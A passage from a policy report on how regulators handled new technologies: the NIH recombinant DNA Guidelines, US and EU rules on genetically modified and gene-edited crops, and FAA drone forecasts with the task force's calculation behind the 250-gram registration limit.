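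An experiment could cause an epidemic only if a microbe escaped the laboratory, survived outside it, and then did harm. Nobody could estimate the harm, so the committee concentrated on escape and survival. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, later summarised the Guidelines as assigning each type of experiment a level of "physical containment" and a level of "biological containment".

Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. P2 added limits on who could enter and precautions against spray. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inward from the corridor and researchers handled cultures in safety cabinets. P4 was for the most dangerous microbes. It had airlocks, and staff had to shower before leaving.

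Biological containment meant using bacteria and DNA carriers that would survive poorly in the wild. For *E. coli*, level EK1 was the standard K-12 strain. EK2 required a weakened system in which no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve the spliced DNA outside laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and people.

The committee treated the two barriers as complementary, and simple arithmetic shows why. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria. If one in 100 million survived, spilling the litre down a drain would still leave about 10,000 live bacteria carrying the foreign DNA. If the barriers fail independently, the factors by which they each reduce the number of survivors multiply.

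The 1976 Guidelines ranked experiments by the committee's suspicions, since no one had measured the risk of any of them. In a "shotgun" experiment, a researcher chops up an animal's entire DNA and puts the pieces into bacteria without knowing what most of them do. A working group at Asilomar had put all such experiments on higher organisms in its top hazard class. It was most suspicious of mammals, whose DNA it thought more likely to contain something that could infect people. For most primate tissue, the Guidelines accordingly required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria, so a laboratory could make up for a less secure building with a weaker bacterium. Few laboratories had either combination. An experiment that moved genes between harmless bacteria known to exchange DNA in nature needed only P1 and EK1.

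The Guidelines also barred researchers for the time being from starting certain work, including any deliberate release of an altered organism into the environment. The ban on release later affected genetically modified crops.

### How the rules loosened

Fredrickson writes that within six months the Guidelines clearly needed revision, mainly because the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted experts on infection. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed old and new evidence on K-12. They concluded, much as Anderson had suggested in 1975, that spliced genes were very unlikely to turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen.

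Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH planned a direct test. Their team spliced the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Some forms of the spliced DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus. Opponents of gene splicing had sued in May 1977 to stop this experiment, and a federal court did not rule for the government until March 1978. The full results came out in 1979, after the first revision of the rules, so that revision probably owed more to the Falmouth workshop. In his memoir, Fredrickson acknowledges that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled" research into how large the risks were.

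The revision took two years. The committee started in January 1977 and proposed a complete rewrite in September. A public hearing followed in December, then special meetings on viruses and plant diseases, a second publication in July 1978, another hearing in September and 170 letters. The new Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment level for others, and began returning responsibility to the biosafety committees of universities and institutes. Unlike the 1976 version, they included a procedure for continuous amendment.

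After that the rules were relaxed quickly. By 1980 some Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee but relaxed the rules further, and by about 1982 the federal government had little left to do.

From the mid-1980s the committee took on a different job, reviewing proposals to put altered genes into patients. It did this in public, while the FDA reviewed the same trials behind closed doors. In 1996 the NIH proposed to end the committee and leave approvals to the FDA, "which holds statutory authority for such approval" (*Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). The committee survived after scientific societies and others objected, but its caseload shrank. About 20 per cent of gene-transfer proposals had historically gone to public review, but only 1 per cent qualified after the NIH narrowed the criteria in 2016.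 In April 2019 the NIH stopped accepting the proposals, saying that this duplicated the FDA's work. It also renamed the committee and gave it a general brief on emerging biotechnology. Local biosafety committees still review these trials.

After fifty years, NIH is proposing to replace the Guidelines, which regulate a technique, with rules about biological hazards in general. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a policy that covers research with anything biological that may endanger human health, including natural disease microbes and toxins. The policy would no longer cover modified plants, and it would let local committees delegate the review of several kinds of low-risk splicing to a few members. As of June, NIH planned to publish the final version in the autumn.

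### Rules without a statute

Fredrickson stresses that the 1976 document contained guidelines, not regulations. Laboratories had to follow them to receive NIH money, and the NIH enforced this condition. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. The NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

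No statute fixed the rules, and the NIH director had long been able to issue guidelines to grant-holders without a hearing, so the agency could in principle change them whenever it liked. But by Fredrickson's account, the text was "practically frozen" for thirty months. The 1976 Guidelines promised frequent revision but set out no procedure for it and gave NIH staff no discretion over small changes. Environmental law also required an impact statement, which the agency did not finish until October 1977, and the NIH's parent department insisted on scrutinising the new draft at length. British officials had instead chosen a short set of minimum rules and let practice develop case by case.

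The NIH could amend its rules because no statute set them, but it could not do so quickly at first. After 1979 it had a working procedure and could relax the rules as evidence arrived. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills and none became law. If one had passed with the 1976 containment levels written into it, Congress would have had to vote again to change those levels.

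The NIH Guidelines did not bind privately funded research. Other federal research agencies soon agreed to apply them to the work they funded, but a government committee concluded in 1977 that only a new law could cover every laboratory in the country. Companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily, and firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production to the advisory committee, although the NIH had limited power to protect the trade secrets in them. Federal officials also asked the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency to extend the rules to industry under existing laws. Some towns acted without waiting for federal legislation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, imposed a temporary ban and then set up a review board composed mostly of non-scientists.

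Voluntary compliance seems to have held. But firms had good reasons to comply while Congress was considering penalties and the technique was still used mainly in academia, and neither condition was sure to last. Under the 2026 draft, institutions without NIH money could still ignore the policy.

### Three objections

Some of the first people to call for caution soon thought the rules too strict. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was demanding an end to the moratorium by the second day of Asilomar. Maxine Singer, who had co-signed the original request to the National Academy, complained by early 1979 that the advisory committee was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the episode probably set research back by two or three years at most, and he blames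 the lack of a procedure for revising the rules more than the initial caution. That seems fair, though he does not show how he arrived at the figure, and even two years is a long delay for a technique on which so much medicine came to depend.

Critics also faulted the agenda. Berg's organising committee left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and discussed little besides the experiments that scientists wanted to do next. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, objects that this took "no cognizance of commercial ventures" or of misuse. The organisers reply that they already had enough to deal with. David Baltimore, who was one of them, told Grace that the participants barely considered dangers more than five years off. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible. Grace mentions that scientists later tried a similar process for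 stem-cell research, apparently without success, because the disputes there were not mainly scientific. Biologists had some claim to authority on safety, and they could answer safety questions without first agreeing on whether anyone should redesign human beings. The advisory committee eventually considered the ethical questions when it took up gene therapy, but by then gene splicing was a decade old.

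The most awkward objection is that the scientists were judging their own work. During Asilomar, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter in which it asked for public participation and doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely alone. Bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists were among those behind the letter. The conference never formally discussed it. The NIH then oversaw research that it also funded and wanted to promote.

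Walters, who was a member of the committee, concedes the theoretical case for separating the two roles but thinks the arrangement worked. The committee met in public, the NIH published thousands of pages of records, and in late 1978 the department widened the membership to include more people from outside science. A better reply is that the scientists' errors ran against their own interests. They wrote rules that kept them out of their own laboratories because they knew too little about infection to see that some of the precautions were unnecessary. A more varied committee might have produced looser rules sooner if it had included a few experts on epidemics.

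### Was the danger new, and was it distant?

Grace asked how novel and remote the dangers of gene splicing had been, in order to learn whether anyone had successfully prepared for the kind of risk people fear from advanced AI.

Her answer on novelty is mixed. Researchers were making organisms that had never existed, by a process that might produce a different range of creatures than evolution had. But laboratories had plenty of experience with mutant microbes, which tended to be feeble, and people had already seen what unfamiliar organisms could do when species were moved between continents. Biologists later learned that DNA often passes between species in nature. Precautions such as gloves, filters and quarantine were also familiar, though molecular biologists had been careless about them.

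Grace's threshold was action at least fifteen years before the expected harm, but she found the risks at Asilomar "overwhelmingly immediate". Scientists had already planned the experiments, and anyone with the right enzyme could do them. The episode is therefore evidence that specialists can pause and write rules for a danger they expect within months, but it offers little evidence about whether an agency could prepare for one a generation away.

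Grace also doubts that the precautions would have worked had the danger been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. If microbes escaped about once a month and better procedures halved that rate, the rules would halve the harm from a microbe that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the escape of one that could end civilisation by only about a month. The clearest benefit was general safety training, which Asilomar forced on a generation of biochemists who had been sucking virus cultures into glass tubes by mouth.

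### Verdict on the four tests

The forecast was wrong for ordinary laboratory work. Fredrickson (1991) and Grace (2015) both report that the feared hazards did not appear, and the evidence on the K-12 strain of E. coli suggests this was more than luck. The strictest rules of 1976 were therefore close to a regulatory false positive. However, the scientists had never claimed that disaster was likely, and a small chance of a new epidemic can justify a pause of several months. This assessment does not cover deliberate misuse, which the rules did not address.

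The NIH acted unusually early, with a committee in place before the Asilomar conference and interim rules as soon as the conference ended. But the agency had no authority over private firms and, more damagingly, no advice from people who understood epidemics.

By early 1977 the NIH's safety rule no longer fit the evidence on risk, but it stayed in force for two more years. From 1979 it fit much better because the NIH could amend it step by step, an early example of what later writers call planned adaptation. The review of gene-therapy trials continued after it had stopped being useful to the NIH, though the public lost an open forum when it ended.

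Scientists gained the most from the rules, since they kept control of their field and avoided a statute. Industry gained a respected committee to vouch for its production plans. The public got safer laboratories and an open record, but waited somewhat longer for the medicines. Scientists wrote the rules that governed them, which is usually a warning sign of regulatory capture, but they made these rules too strict.

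## Genetically modified crops and the choice of what triggers regulation

The NIH Guidelines of 1976 barred researchers from releasing altered organisms outdoors, but by the early 1980s companies wanted to plant engineered crops in open fields. Biologists warned that these crops might become weeds, or pass new genes to wild relatives that would then become weeds. The United States and the European Community both acted on this forecast before any farmer had grown an engineered crop commercially, but they chose different triggers, the features that make a plant subject to regulation.

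A product trigger bases regulation on the finished plant's traits, such as whether it makes a toxin or spreads like a weed, while a process trigger bases it on how the breeder made the plant. Breeders have produced herbicide-tolerant rapeseed both by genetic engineering and by older methods. Regulators using a product trigger would treat the two plants alike, while those using a process trigger would review only the engineered one. Supporters of product triggers argue that identical plants carry identical risks. The practical case for a process trigger is that nobody knows which products of a new technique will turn out badly, and an official can find out whether a breeder used the technique without first studying the plant.

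### The American framework of 1986

In the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group to decide whether laws written for conventionally bred organisms were adequate for engineered ones. The group concluded that they mostly were, with some extra requirements for microbes. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) gives three reasons: existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, they would give firms more certainty, and no single statute seemed likely to suit products ranging from vaccines to pesticides.

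The group also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry". In its announcement, the White House predicted that biotechnology would become "a major industrial force" (Reagan Library, 1986). Monsanto, which was developing engineered crops, wanted federal oversight too, because it would reassure buyers.

The framework assigned products to agencies by use. The FDA handled foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency handled pesticides and some microbes, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handled plants. According to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*, the policy was based on the assumption that the process of biotechnology posed no special risks.

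The agencies still needed a way to choose which organisms to review. The Environmental Protection Agency abandoned its "process-based" approach in 1986 (Hoffmann 2013), but the framework then singled out pathogens and "intergeneric" organisms, which combine genes from dissimilar sources. Critics objected that all other organisms escaped scrutiny.

APHIS had the most awkward legal position because its statutes gave it power only over plant pests. These are organisms that injure plants or make them ill, and crops such as corn are not among them. In 1987 the agency therefore decided to treat an engineered plant as a pest if the developer had used a plant pest to make it. Most developers had, because the usual tool was *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that gives plants tumours by inserting DNA into their cells. Developers removed the tumour genes and kept the bacterium's ability to insert DNA.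 Anyone who wanted to plant such a crop or move it between states needed a permit. From 1993, for certain species, developers could notify APHIS instead of getting a permit. They could also petition the agency, with extensive data, to stop regulating a plant altogether.

The American government announced that it would regulate products based on their characteristics, but it decided which modified plants to regulate by asking whether the developer had used a plant pest to make them. This was a poor guide to risk, since using a disarmed bacterium to modify corn does not turn the corn into a pest. The test also covered most modified crops only as long as nearly all developers used plant pests to make them.

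### Crops that the plant-pest trigger missed

The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro found a way around the trigger before gene editing was common. It first made a creeping bentgrass that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The bentgrass contained DNA from plant pests, so APHIS regulated it. It escaped from field trials in Oregon, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. Scotts then made a glyphosate-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass with no plant-pest DNA, using a "gene gun" that shoots DNA-coated metal particles into cells. In July 2011 APHIS concluded that the bluegrass fell outside its rules, although it had the same trait as the bentgrass and also spreads.

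APHIS could have closed this gap with its power over noxious weeds, which are plants harmful to crops, livestock, public health or the environment. Congress had widened that power in 2000, but the agency listed weeds by species or variety, so an engineered plant counted as a noxious weed only if its ordinary counterpart did.

APHIS knew about the problem for most of two decades. It announced a review of its rules in 2004, according to the federal district court ruling in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (N.D. Cal. 2024), and the department's inspector general urged it to use its powers over weeds in 2005 and again in 2015. APHIS proposed a new rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal seven years later. In January 2017 it tried again, warning that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if the developer had not used a plant pest. It withdrew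 that proposal in November, citing complaints that the rule would hinder innovation.

APHIS replaced the trigger in May 2020 with a rule known as SECURE. The agency now based its decisions on the new trait and the biochemical mechanism behind it, rather than on whether a plant pest had been involved. It exempted plants that a conventional breeder could have produced, and plants whose combination of species, trait and mechanism it had already reviewed. It did not use its powers over weeds, although they had been the reason for starting the review. By late 2024 it had exempted at least 99 new plants.

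Farming and food-safety groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck down the entire rule. He found that APHIS had spent more than a decade explaining why it should use its authority over noxious weeds, then declined to use it without mentioning those reasons. He also faulted the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could produce. APHIS had relied on a 1989 report that such plants pose manageable risks, and had ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study which concluded that regulators should not assume this.

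Donato did not find that any crop was dangerous. He upheld the exemption for traits that APHIS had already reviewed, because the agency had acknowledged the 2002 study's objections to it and answered them using thirty years of its own assessments. He also let plants already on the market under the 2020 rule keep their status. The agency lost mainly because it had explained its decisions badly, and it could in principle adopt much the same exemptions if it gave better reasons.

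Twenty-two years after APHIS began its review, the 1987 trigger is back in force and the agency has not yet replaced it. *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* records that APHIS brought back the old procedures in stages between January and March 2025. In May 2026 the agency asked the public whether engineered organisms pose materially different plant-pest risks from conventional ones, according to Daily Intake's *USDA Requests Input on Regulation of Modified Organisms* (2026). The department meant to publish a proposed rule in July, but the law firm Bergeson & Campbell later found that it had not appeared. In November the department was still processing a petition for an engineered corn under the old rules, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

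### Europe's directives and the ruling of 2018

The European Community wrote new law instead of adapting old statutes. Its 1990 directive and the 2001 directive that replaced it cover organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Before each release, including field trials, a developer must submit an environmental risk assessment and obtain official consent. Regulations adopted in 2003 added requirements for labels and for records that trace products through the food chain.

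The 2001 directive's exemption for an older form of mutagenesis later caused most of the trouble. Since the mid-twentieth century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to create random mutations in the DNA of seeds, then kept the few useful plants. The directive exempts this method because breeders had used it for so long without apparent harm.

Gene editing also causes mutations, but in a chosen place. An enzyme such as CRISPR-Cas9 cuts the DNA at a particular sequence, and the cell often deletes or changes a few letters when it repairs the cut. The finished plant need not contain any foreign DNA. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups asked the French government to ban herbicide-tolerant crops produced by newer forms of mutagenesis, and a French court referred the dispute to the European Court of Justice.

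On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since 2001. This was a reasonable reading, because legislators had exempted the older methods for their safety record and the new ones had none. But a plant with one deliberate deletion now needed full authorisation, even though plants with many random mutations were exempt.

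Inspectors could not enforce the distinction either. The European network of laboratories that test for engineered organisms reported in 2023 that no test can distinguish identical DNA sequences by how they arose. Inspectors could therefore be unable to tell a shipment of gene-edited grain from a country without such rules apart from ordinary grain. By 2021 the European Commission had concluded that its law on modified organisms was not fit for gene-edited plants.

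### The European law of 2026

The Commission proposed a replacement in July 2023, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) became law in June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*), but most of it applies only from July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the 2001 directive. The Commission is still preparing the detailed rules and collected evidence for them in August and September.

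The law covers plants that breeders have edited at targeted points in their DNA, or to which they have added genetic material from species that can be crossed with them. Category 1 plants are those that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The law limits the size of some changes and how many a plant may contain, but allows deletions of any length. Officials check these criteria without assessing risk, and a plant that meets them is exempt from the law on modified organisms. All other plants the law covers fall into category 2 and still need risk assessment, authorisation and labels. Plants with genes from species that cannot be crossed with them remain fully under the law on modified organisms.

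Officials still use breeding method to decide which plants to examine, and only then look at the plant itself. The law firm Osborne Clarke is therefore only partly right to describe this as a move from how a plant was made to its final genetic make-up. Edited plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. Legislators excluded the herbicide-tolerant plants because careless use breeds resistant weeds and leads farmers to spray more, which they acknowledge happens "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a herbicide-tolerant plant from older mutagenesis remains exempt.

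The Commission can update the criteria for category 1 as the science changes, without a new vote on the whole law, though either Parliament or the Council can block an update. It must also set up a monitoring programme. Three to seven years after the first decision, it must report on how the law is working, and two to three years after that report it must carry out a full evaluation. The American rule of 1987 came with no comparable provisions.

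### One corn plant under both systems

Waxy corn has a natural mutation that leaves nearly all its starch in a single form, which food companies use as a thickener. Breeders have sold it for decades. The seed company DuPont Pioneer made its own version by deleting the relevant gene from high-yielding corn with CRISPR, leaving no foreign DNA in the final plant. The European column below lists the legal requirements for such a plant.

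| Period | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 to July 2018 | APHIS confirms by letter that it does not regulate the corn, which contains no plant-pest DNA | Legal status unsettled |
| July 2018 to May 2020 | No change | Full authorisation as a modified organism |
| May 2020 to December 2024 | Exempt, because APHIS carried earlier clearances over into the new rule | No change |
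| Since December 2024 | Outside the restored rules, again because no plant pest is involved | No change until July 2028 |
| From July 2028 | Depends on a rule that APHIS has yet to propose | Probably category 1: no risk assessment, labels on seed but not on food, and no use in organic farming |

APHIS has never had to assess whether this corn was safe, and it would have given the same answer for a riskier plant made with the same tools. In Europe, the developer would have had to prove the corn safe, even though farmers could already buy a conventional version. Neither result depended much on the corn itself. In the month it cleared the corn, APHIS also cleared a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited to resist browning. The new European law covers only plants, so in Europe the mushroom remains under the 2001 directive.

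### Evidence on safety, time and cost

The fullest review of the results is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The committee examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. But it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds, caused by farmers' overreliance on glyphosate, a major agricultural problem. It recommended that regulators choose plants for testing by how new and potentially hazardous their characteristics are, regardless of how they were bred.

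This is strong evidence about the crops that companies sold, but weaker evidence that those crops didn't need checking, because developers and regulators had screened them first. In the 1990s Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans meant for animal feed, to make them more nutritious. Tests showed that the soybeans would set off reactions in people allergic to the nuts, and the company dropped the project. That near miss suggests that food testing was worth doing, although a product trigger would have caught the soybean just as well.

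Approval was slow in both the United States and the European Union. In *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (2017), Smart, Blum and Wesseler calculated an average of 2,467 days in the United States for 1998 to 2015, and 1,763 days in the EU for 1996 to 2015. The shorter European average does not show that Europe was more welcoming, because the American count starts with field trials and most European approvals were for importing food and animal feed. European farmers have grown almost no engineered crops commercially except one insect-resistant maize, authorised in 1998 and planted mainly in Spain.

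A 2011 survey for the industry group CropLife International put the average cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at $136 million, of which about $35 million was for regulatory testing and registration. The companies surveyed were large and had reason to stress the burden, but even a fraction of that sum is more than most universities and small breeders can afford. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products* acknowledged that the complexity of the American system creates difficulties for small and mid-sized firms. Most engineered crops on the market, notably corn, soybeans and cotton, have come from a few big companies and are planted on a vast scale.

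There are exceptions, such as the virus-resistant papaya that public researchers developed, which rescued Hawaii's growers in the late 1990s. In January 2020, the State University of New York asked APHIS to deregulate an American chestnut engineered to survive the blight that had nearly wiped out the species. The agency agreed on 28 August 2026, according to *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026). Six and a half years is a long wait for a tree with no commercial sponsor, though some of the delay came from the discovery that the researchers had been working with a different line of trees from the one they had described.

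### The case for consent and traceability

Safety was not the only purpose of Europe's approach, so the safety record does not settle the argument over it. In 2006, traces of an unapproved engineered rice made by Bayer were found in American long-grain rice. Nobody fell ill, but foreign buyers restricted imports, prices dropped, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. A review limited to whether a plant is dangerous would not consider that kind of loss. In the SECURE case, Judge Donato accepted that farmers had good reason to fear contamination of their crops, and allowed their organisations to sue on that basis.

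Under the European system, a developer needs consent before releasing an engineered crop into an environment it shares with other people, and member states may ban the cultivation of an authorised crop on their own territory. Traceability lets organic farmers and shoppers avoid engineered plants for whatever reason they like, and lets officials withdraw a product if a fault appears later. The 2002 American study that Donato cited also gave some support to regulation triggered by the process used to make a crop. It found that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk compared with conventional breeding, but still concluded that it was a useful and justifiable trigger for an initial review.

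Organic certification already relies on records of how farmers produced the food, and its customers find the label useful. This weakens the usual objection that it makes no sense to label two identical plants differently. Fraud is a more serious problem, because no laboratory could catch a seller who lied about gene editing.

The 2026 law still requires some tracking of Category 1 plants. Their seed must be labelled, a public database will list them, and organic farmers may not use them, but the food sold to shoppers will carry no label. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) quotes the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe, which complains of "invisible and undetectable" plants. Other critics fear that patents on edited plants will strengthen the largest seed companies. Developers must disclose what they know about the patents, and the Commission must assess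 the effects on breeders and farmers a year after the first products reach the market. Disclosure will not help a small breeder who cannot afford the licence, so protection for small breeders will depend largely on whether the Commission acts on its findings.

### Verdict on the four tests

The forecast was mostly wrong about the crops that reached the market, which have not proved dangerous to eat or become serious weeds themselves. Harm came instead from overuse of the herbicides sold with them and from unwanted mixing with other crops. Some of the feared harms may have been avoided because developers tested their plants first, so the rules as a whole were not regulatory false positives.

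Both governments had regulatory capacity in place years before the first commercial crops, with the American rule of 1987 and the European directive of 1990. APHIS's legal authority was weaker, and although Congress strengthened it in 2000, the agency never applied its new powers to engineered plants as a group.

Neither trigger suited gene-edited plants. Under the American one, plants could avoid review entirely, whatever their traits, while the European one required full authorisation even for plants that conventional breeders could have produced. Europe will have taken ten years from the court ruling to put a remedy into effect. The United States had a remedy for four and a half years, but it is no longer in effect.

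The American system served large seed companies and the farmers who bought from them better than it served small developers or farmers who wanted to keep their crops free of engineered genes. The European system gave consumers and organic growers a real choice, but it burdened public researchers and small breeders, and Europe kept importing engineered animal feed. Large companies could afford to comply with either system, and they stand to gain from looser rules if their patents cover the new plants.

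## Drones and the use of numerical forecasts

The biologists who warned about gene splicing and engineered crops did not say how likely or how large the harm would be. The FAA published numerical forecasts about drones almost every year, and it used a written calculation to set the weight at which owners must register them. The forecasts became useful once the agency had registrations to count. The calculation was mostly guesswork, but regulators in several countries copied the resulting weight limit.

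### Forecasts and later counts

In 2011 the FAA expected 25,000 small drones by 2020 and, as Aviation Week reported, 30,000 by 2030. According to the FAA's 2021 forecast, American owners had registered 488,043 commercial drones by the end of 2020. That is nearly twenty times the number expected for 2020, even if the 2011 figure left out hobbyists.

The FAA's 2016 forecast that drone sales would reach 7 million a year by 2020 was much too high. State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases 2016 to 2036 Aerospace Forecast* breaks the figure down into 4.3 million for hobbyists and 2.7 million for businesses. Nobody keeps a full count of drone sales, but most drones sold in the United States are imported, and customs officers have counted imports by weight class since 2022. In 2023, the peak year, they counted 655,700 drones of up to 250 grams and 373,800 heavier ones of up to 55 pounds, a total of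 about a million, or a seventh of the forecast. Even this may be too high, because the FAA's 2026 forecast gives two different figures for 2025 imports of the heavier group, about 42,000 and 85,500.

The 2016 figures were also inconsistent. According to Aviation Today (2016), the FAA and the consultancy Teal Group expected a fleet of 32,800 drones in 2016 and 542,500 in 2020. This must be the commercial fleet, since the FAA expected hobbyists to buy 1.9 million drones in 2016 alone. But the FAA also expected businesses to buy 600,000 that year, which is compatible with a fleet of 32,800 only if hardly any of them went into regular service.

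In 2017 the FAA forecast that by 2021 there would be 442,000 commercial drones, possibly as many as 1.6 million, and more than 3.5 million hobby drones. The table compares these forecasts with the counts the agency published later.

| Made in | What the FAA forecast | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Small drones in 2020 | 25,000 | 488,043 commercial drones ever registered, and an estimated 1.44 million hobby drones |
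| 2016 | Sales in 2020 | 7 million | No count; imports peaked at about 1 million in 2023 |
| 2016 | Commercial fleet in 2020 | 542,500 | 488,043 ever registered |
| 2017 | Commercial fleet in 2021 | 442,000 (high case 1.6 million) | 622,055 ever registered; about 328,000 active |
| 2017 | Hobby fleet in 2021 | Over 3.5 million | 1.58 million estimated from all registrations; 607,177 active |
| 2022 | Commercial drones in 2025 | 834,000 ever registered; 339,000 active | 1,074,451 ever registered; 424,516 active |

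The 2017 forecast of 442,000 commercial drones was too low compared with the 622,055 registered since 2016, but too high compared with the 328,000 whose registrations were still active. The high case of 1.6 million was far above both counts. A business must register each drone separately, and the registration lasts three years. The larger count includes drones that have crashed or are no longer used, while the smaller one excludes registrations that owners cancelled or let lapse. The active count is more useful to a regulator worried about accidents, since unused drones cannot cause them.

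Hobbyists' drones are harder to count because hobbyists register themselves, not each drone, and can fly as many as they like. The FAA therefore has to estimate how many each person owns. In its 2026 forecast, it reports survey averages of 2.8 drones for most registrants and 5.0 for the most enthusiastic, and says these yield an active fleet of 1.59 million in 2025. But multiplying the averages by the number of registrants it gives for each group (296,277 and 26,802) yields only about 0.96 million, so the agency may have left out a step.

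Short-range forecasts did much better. For 2020 and 2021, the FAA's forecasts from the year before were within about 5 per cent of its later figures for both hobby and commercial drones. The hobby result is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the later figure was itself an estimate that used similar assumptions about ownership. The commercial result is a fair test, because the FAA compared its forecast with actual registrations. The improvement came largely from registration, which gave the FAA monthly numbers to extrapolate that it did not have before December 2015.

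### Forecasting a market that depends on the rules

The number of drones depends partly on what the FAA allows, so the agency must decide whether to include its own future rules in its forecasts. Its approach has varied. The 2011 projection assumed that new rules would arrive. In 2018, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, the agency assumed that the limits on flying would stay the same. In its 2022 forecast, the FAA attributed much of the expected growth in commercial drones to clearer rules. The 2026 forecast leaves out proposed rules that the agency has not yet adopted.

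The FAA will forecast too many drones if it counts on a rule that then runs late. Leaving out a rule meant to allow more flying will make the forecast too low just when the agency has to decide how strict the rule should be. A pair of forecasts, with and without the rule, would be more useful than either one alone.

Expecting a new rule can also distort the data used in forecasts. Commercial flights of drones above 55 pounds need individual exemptions, and the FAA used to forecast the number of these drones from the exemptions it granted. Recently, exemptions fell while registrations of heavy drones rose. The agency suspects that many operators are delaying their applications because they expect permanent rules. It has stopped relying on exemptions and now uses imports, among other data, to forecast growth from more than 8,000 heavy drones in 2025 to about 55,500 in 2030. But imports are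 also unreliable, because federal policy now discourages Chinese supply. American imports of drones of all sizes fell to about 56,000 in 2025.

### The calculation behind the 250-gram limit

In October 2015 the FAA asked a task force of 25 companies and associations to design a registration system. The members met for three days in early November, and on 21 November they recommended exempting owners of drones weighing 250 grams (0.55 pounds) or less. The FAA adopted the limit the next month. The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) explains the reasoning in two parts.

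The task force first worked out how heavy a drone must be before its fall becomes dangerous. It took from earlier studies the figure that an object striking someone's head with 80 joules of energy has a 30 per cent chance of killing them. A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. At that speed its energy is

energy = (mass² × gravity) ÷ (air density × area × drag coefficient)

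The drag coefficient measures how much air resistance a shape creates. The task force assumed a coefficient of 0.3 and a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimetres, an area of 0.02 square metres. With these values, a kinetic energy of 80 joules corresponds to a mass of about 245 grams, which the members rounded to 250.

They then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone:

deaths per flight hour = failures per hour × people per square metre × area of the drone × share of people exposed × chance that a hit kills

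The calculation assumed one failure every 100 hours, a population density of 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), which is that of a fairly dense town, and 20 per cent of people outdoors and unprotected. The result was 0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 4.7 deaths per 100 million flight hours.

The task force's arithmetic is right, but the area it used is questionable. It started with the area of a person as well as the drone's, but the person's area cancels out of the formula, leaving only the drone's 0.02 square metres. This in effect treats each person as a point, whereas a real drone hits someone if any part of it touches any part of them. If a head measures about 15 by 20 centimetres, the drone's centre can land anywhere in an area of about 0.1 square metres and still hit it, which makes the risk five times as high.

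The next table changes one input at a time. Most of the alternative values come from *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (Stockwell and Schulman, 2016).

| Input | Task force's value | Alternative | Deaths per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as in the report | | | 4.7 |
| Time between failures | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 0.47 |
| | | 10 hours | 47 |
| People per square mile | 10,000 | 26,000 (New York City) | 12 |
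| | | 3 (rural Wyoming) | 0.001 |
| Share of people exposed | 20% | 100% (a beach) | 23 |
| Chance that a hit kills | 30% | 100% | 16 |
| | | 1% | 0.16 |
| Area in which a drone hits someone | 0.02 m² | 0.1 m² | 23 |

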